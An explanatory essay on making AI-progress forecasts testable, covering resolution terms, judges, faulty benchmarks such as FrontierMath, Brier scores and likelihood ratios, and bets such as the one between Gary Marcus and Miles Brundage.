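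The date can matter as much as the event. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. No o-series model solved one that year, but by November 2026 a mathematician and Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. If McLau's forecast hadn't specified the date and the kind of system, it would now look right. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert also gave 60%, but to the much weaker claim that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

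Some forecasters specify the hour at which a score will be checked. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the Humanity's Last Exam scores shown in a named column of one organisation's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time that day. Naming the source is sensible because different testers often report different scores for the same model.

A forecaster also needs a rule for contamination. Manifold's rule lets the judge adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that test items in the training data substantially raised it. Outsiders rarely get such evidence, so it is safer to use tasks newer than the model.

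A forecaster must also specify who decides the result. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one person refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. For Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, the market's creator planned to judge by general consensus and declined to bet because that standard wasn't well defined. Naming one judge avoids this vagueness but can create a conflict of interest. Eli Lifland, who judges the Tier 4 question, also decided the results of a 2025 forecasting survey he took part in. He explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he therefore committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard.

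Finally, the forecaster has to give a probability, because "progress may well stall" is compatible with any outcome. The forecaster should also record the exact wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) describes a survey in which people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when answering in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

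### What happens if the benchmark is faulty

FrontierMath shows why the terms should also cover errors in the test. Under the Tier 4 question on Manifold, an updated version of comparable difficulty replaces the original, but under Manifold's *Will an AI achieve 80% performance*, which covers Tiers 1–3, only the original benchmark counts. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* had a Tier 4 part with a deadline of September 2026. Metaculus annulled it, perhaps because Epoch AI had replaced the problem set in June.

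These rules can lead to very different results. If Lifland accepts the corrected Tier 4 as comparable and the cost as reasonable, OpenAI's reported score of 97.6% puts the result in the top bracket, 90% or more. Traders gave that bracket a 4% chance after GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38%. The original Tiers 1–3 had so many faulty problems that even a perfect mathematician might have scored only 57%, well short of 80%. Annulment is fair to both sides but leaves the forecast untested.

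A better rule is to drop or correct the faulty items and mark the saved answers again. Re-marking works only when the fault is in the answer key or the grader. In January 2026 Epoch AI also found an error in the wording of one Tier 4 problem, so it had to rerun models on the corrected problem, and it reran only those that had scored over 10%. The terms should therefore specify who will pay for new runs, and how many items can change before the forecast moves to a second benchmark named by both sides.

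A publisher can also drop a measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one question in the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April, so none of the forecasts on that question could be scored.

### The remix claim as three forecasts

Testing the claim that language models only remix, and that their progress will therefore level off below human experts, requires three separate forecasts. The forecasts below cover any system built around a language model that outsiders can test. The system may use tools, search and further training on its own graded attempts, but no person may help during a task. Both sides choose the panel that judges the results. The probabilities are those a fairly confident sceptic might give.

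- **Plateau (60%):** The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise less than half as much in 2028 and 2029 together as it did in 2026 and 2027 together.
- **Ceiling (70%):** By the end of 2035, no system will match experienced professionals on 200 paid jobs, drawn at random from those that firms in ten occupations finished in the month before the test. To match them, it must win or tie at least half of the blind comparisons, at no more than five times the professional's fee.
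- **Impossibility (80%):** By the end of 2045, no language model will work out an equivalent of a concept that researchers have removed from its training data, as in the experiment with negative numbers. At least five well-funded teams must have tried, each with a different concept.

If the plateau forecast came true, it would show that progress on the index slowed in those two years. It wouldn't show why, whether the slowdown would last, or anything about remixing or human experts. The index might also flatten because its benchmarks were saturated, so the forecast should be void unless, say, ten of them still have top scores below 80%.

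Developers might also have agreed to stop training larger models. The forecaster could allow for this by making the forecast count only if somebody trains a model with at least five times the compute of the largest 2027 model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that conditional forecasts like this differ from causal ones. Developers are more likely to pay for such a model if smaller ones keep improving, so the condition is more likely to be met when progress is fast. The forecast therefore wouldn't show what more compute would do if progress had stalled.

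The ceiling forecast compares AI directly with human experts. A single system that passes the test would refute it, whether or not the system was remixing. If no system passes, there may be a ceiling, but there may also be a less interesting explanation, such as high running costs or a lack of interest in those occupations. The test uses experienced professionals rather than the best people in the world, so a sceptic whose claim is about the best people should specify that in advance.

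One success would refute the impossibility forecast too. But models might keep failing to form the missing concepts and still pass the test of professional work, because most paid work may not need a new concept. Remixing would then be enough for professional work, even if the sceptic is right that models can do nothing more.

The third forecast can be scored in 2045, but failure by then wouldn't prove that success is impossible. Suppose somebody gives even odds to two views, that success is impossible and that it has a 5% chance in each year that people try. Under the second view, the probability of twenty years of failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After those twenty years, the probability of "never" rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 74%. After forty years it is about 89%. It never reaches 100%, but one clean success would reduce it to zero. The calculation assumes that people keep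 trying, which is why the forecast requires five well-funded teams.

One current dispute about a limit on AI is almost testable. AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that they may level off around there, because much of what they still can't predict is chance. In a 2010 study, Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Astral Codex Ten counters that leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable, gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond people, and expects the answer in a year or two. The dispute has a proposed cause, a rough date and a probability, but testing it also requires a numerical threshold for "far beyond".

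### Why the test has to divide the two sides

Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that a system will pass the test of professional work by 2035, and an opponent gives 70%. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If a system passes, the sceptic scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the opponent (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

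The Brier score grades each forecaster separately. We can compare their views using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If a system passes, the ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1 in favour of the opponent. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible should then give the opponent's view a probability of 7/8, or about 88%. If no system passes, the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1 in favour of the sceptic.

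If both forecasters had said 70%, both would score 0.09 when a system passed, and the ratio would be 1. We would learn something about AI, but the result wouldn't help settle their dispute.

The 2025 survey included people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and people who expected this to happen later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results gave little reason to prefer either view. Epoch AI mentions two well-known forecasters, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree by decades about when AI will match people. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards that point. Another benchmark question won't settle their dispute if they both expect the same score.

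*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a question on which Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) do disagree. They defined a crash by revenue thresholds for three prominent companies, including a quarter by the end of 2026 in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion. Remmelt gave this about a 25% chance and Marcus about 4%. A crash would favour Remmelt's forecast by about 6 to 1. No crash would favour Marcus's by only 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1, because Remmelt also thought a crash unlikely. A year without a crash is therefore only weak evidence against such a pessimist.

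### How specified forecasts have fared

The 2025 survey had 421 participants, most of them fairly junior and expecting rapid progress. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
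| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good on the whole, although the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Specifying a question precisely makes such errors visible but doesn't prevent them. A smaller group did worse on the same mathematics benchmark. In February 2025, the median forecast among 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was above the result.

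The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records, has underestimated AI progress on at least one measure. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

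The forecast was clearly too low under its own rules, but that result is weak evidence that programming ability arrived five years early. The problem set changes over time, so later scores could be lower, although the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. According to a reader's comment on the survey, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, the standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points.

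In April and May 2026 the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median "superforecaster" 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with nearly eight months of the year left.

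Metaculus's best-known question on the subject, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one system to do four things. It must pass a version of the Turing test taken from a chatbot contest. It must work out what pronouns refer to in sentences that need common sense, known as Winograd schemas. It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, using images of the exam pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

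In February 2025 the median date on Metaculus was October 2027. It moved to April 2027 by the end of August, returned to October 2027 two months later, and was August 2028 by late July 2026. Overall, the median moved ten months later while AI systems improved quickly on nearly every measure.

Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, but they may also doubt that anyone will bother to put one system through four old-fashioned tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, counted every test except the Atari game as passed by February 2026. But he credited the passes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires a single system. A later model could probably pass those three tests, but the question can't resolve until someone shows one system passing all four. The median forecast is therefore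 a poor measure of when AI will be "weakly general" in the ordinary sense.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus has done more than most sceptics to attach tests to his claims. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered Musk a bet about the future of AI. In December 2024 Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

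1. Follow a new film, summarise it accurately and answer questions about its characters and plot.
2. Do the same for new novels.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user.
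7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries on the same terms.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. Readers can infer much less about Marcus's beliefs from the stakes, and the terms include a warning against doing so. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

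The bet covers most of the terms a forecast needs. The film and novels must be new to the system, and it may not read reviews of them. Ten completely separate systems don't count, although some tailoring to each task is fine. Judges whom both men accept have broad discretion and may take months. They also decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, with a suggested limit of a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of work. A task can still count as achieved by AI if nobody has tried it because there is no money in it. Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has no such provision for the Atari game.

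The bet's weak point is how it combines the tasks. Marcus wins against Brundage if any three remain out of reach for AI, and the list includes Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. If AI could do the other seven tasks but not these three, Marcus would still win, even if AI had taken over a great deal of expert work.

The bet is still open, with more than a year to run. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, which bears on the video-game task, though those games are far simpler than commercial ones. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is impressive evidence for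 the tenth task, but the agreed test is to translate each of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The same proof might count as a discovery under the ninth task, but the judges would have to decide how much Claude's human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, contributed and what "Nobel-quality" means in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. *AI #196* calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. This is only one critic's view, but it suggests that AI has a good chance of failing the book and screenplay tasks, which would give Marcus at least two of the three failures he needs.

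### Precise questions that miss what matters

A common objection is that a question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to matter. The Winograd schemas support this objection. According to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, researchers designed them so that systems couldn't succeed by using statistics from large collections of text, but such statistics worked much better than anyone had expected. A forecaster who used the schemas as a test of understanding would have had a clear result and still not known whether the systems understood anything.

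If a forecast's terms are vague, people will argue about whether it came true. In the middle of the year, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded some of its author's predictions from January. Whether AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad was easy to grade, since several systems got perfect scores. Another prediction was that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the papers alone, so the prediction was graded ambiguous.

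A set of linked questions can cover more of the original claim while keeping each question precise. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower progress than many others, offered a bet that one badly chosen benchmark couldn't decide. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included high scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of mathematics, and a training run on hardware worth a billion dollars.

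For the remix claim, the set might include the test of professional work, the experiments with missing concepts and the comparison of research questions after five years. Suppose the sceptic gives AI a 10% chance of success on each, and the opponent gives it 70%. If AI succeeds on two of the three, the combined likelihood ratio is 7 × 7 × (0.3/0.9), about 16 to 1 in the opponent's favour. This assumes that each person considers the three results independent. If one breakthrough would let AI succeed on all three, the evidence is weaker than 16 to 1, so tests of very different abilities provide stronger evidence.

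A forecaster can also add a linked question about whether the main question measured what it was meant to. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve only after a system has met Metaculus's criteria for general AI. The question's author will then decide whether that system counts as general AI. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. Very few people have traded on it, so that figure is weak evidence, but other forecasters could easily add a similar question to their own forecasts.

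The sceptic and the opponent can agree now on the ten occupations and the sampling method, and an outsider can pick the 200 jobs in 2035. Developers can then train for accountancy in general but not for those particular accounts, and the sample will include the dull and messy jobs that benchmark designers tend to leave out. But the jobs may happen to be easy or hard that month, so professionals have to do the same ones for comparison, which makes the test expensive.

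Before the result is known, both sides should also agree that the criteria are fair. Marcus and Brundage's tenth task originally covered arbitrary proofs. They limited it to papers that rely on mathematics already available in a computer-checkable form after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who devised the task. They did not specify how many extra pages a system might have to read to reach that mathematics. The change made the task easier for AI, but Marcus could accept it without embarrassment because it came three years before the deadline. If they made the same change in December 2027, when a system was failing on exactly the excluded proofs, it would look like changing the test to suit the result.
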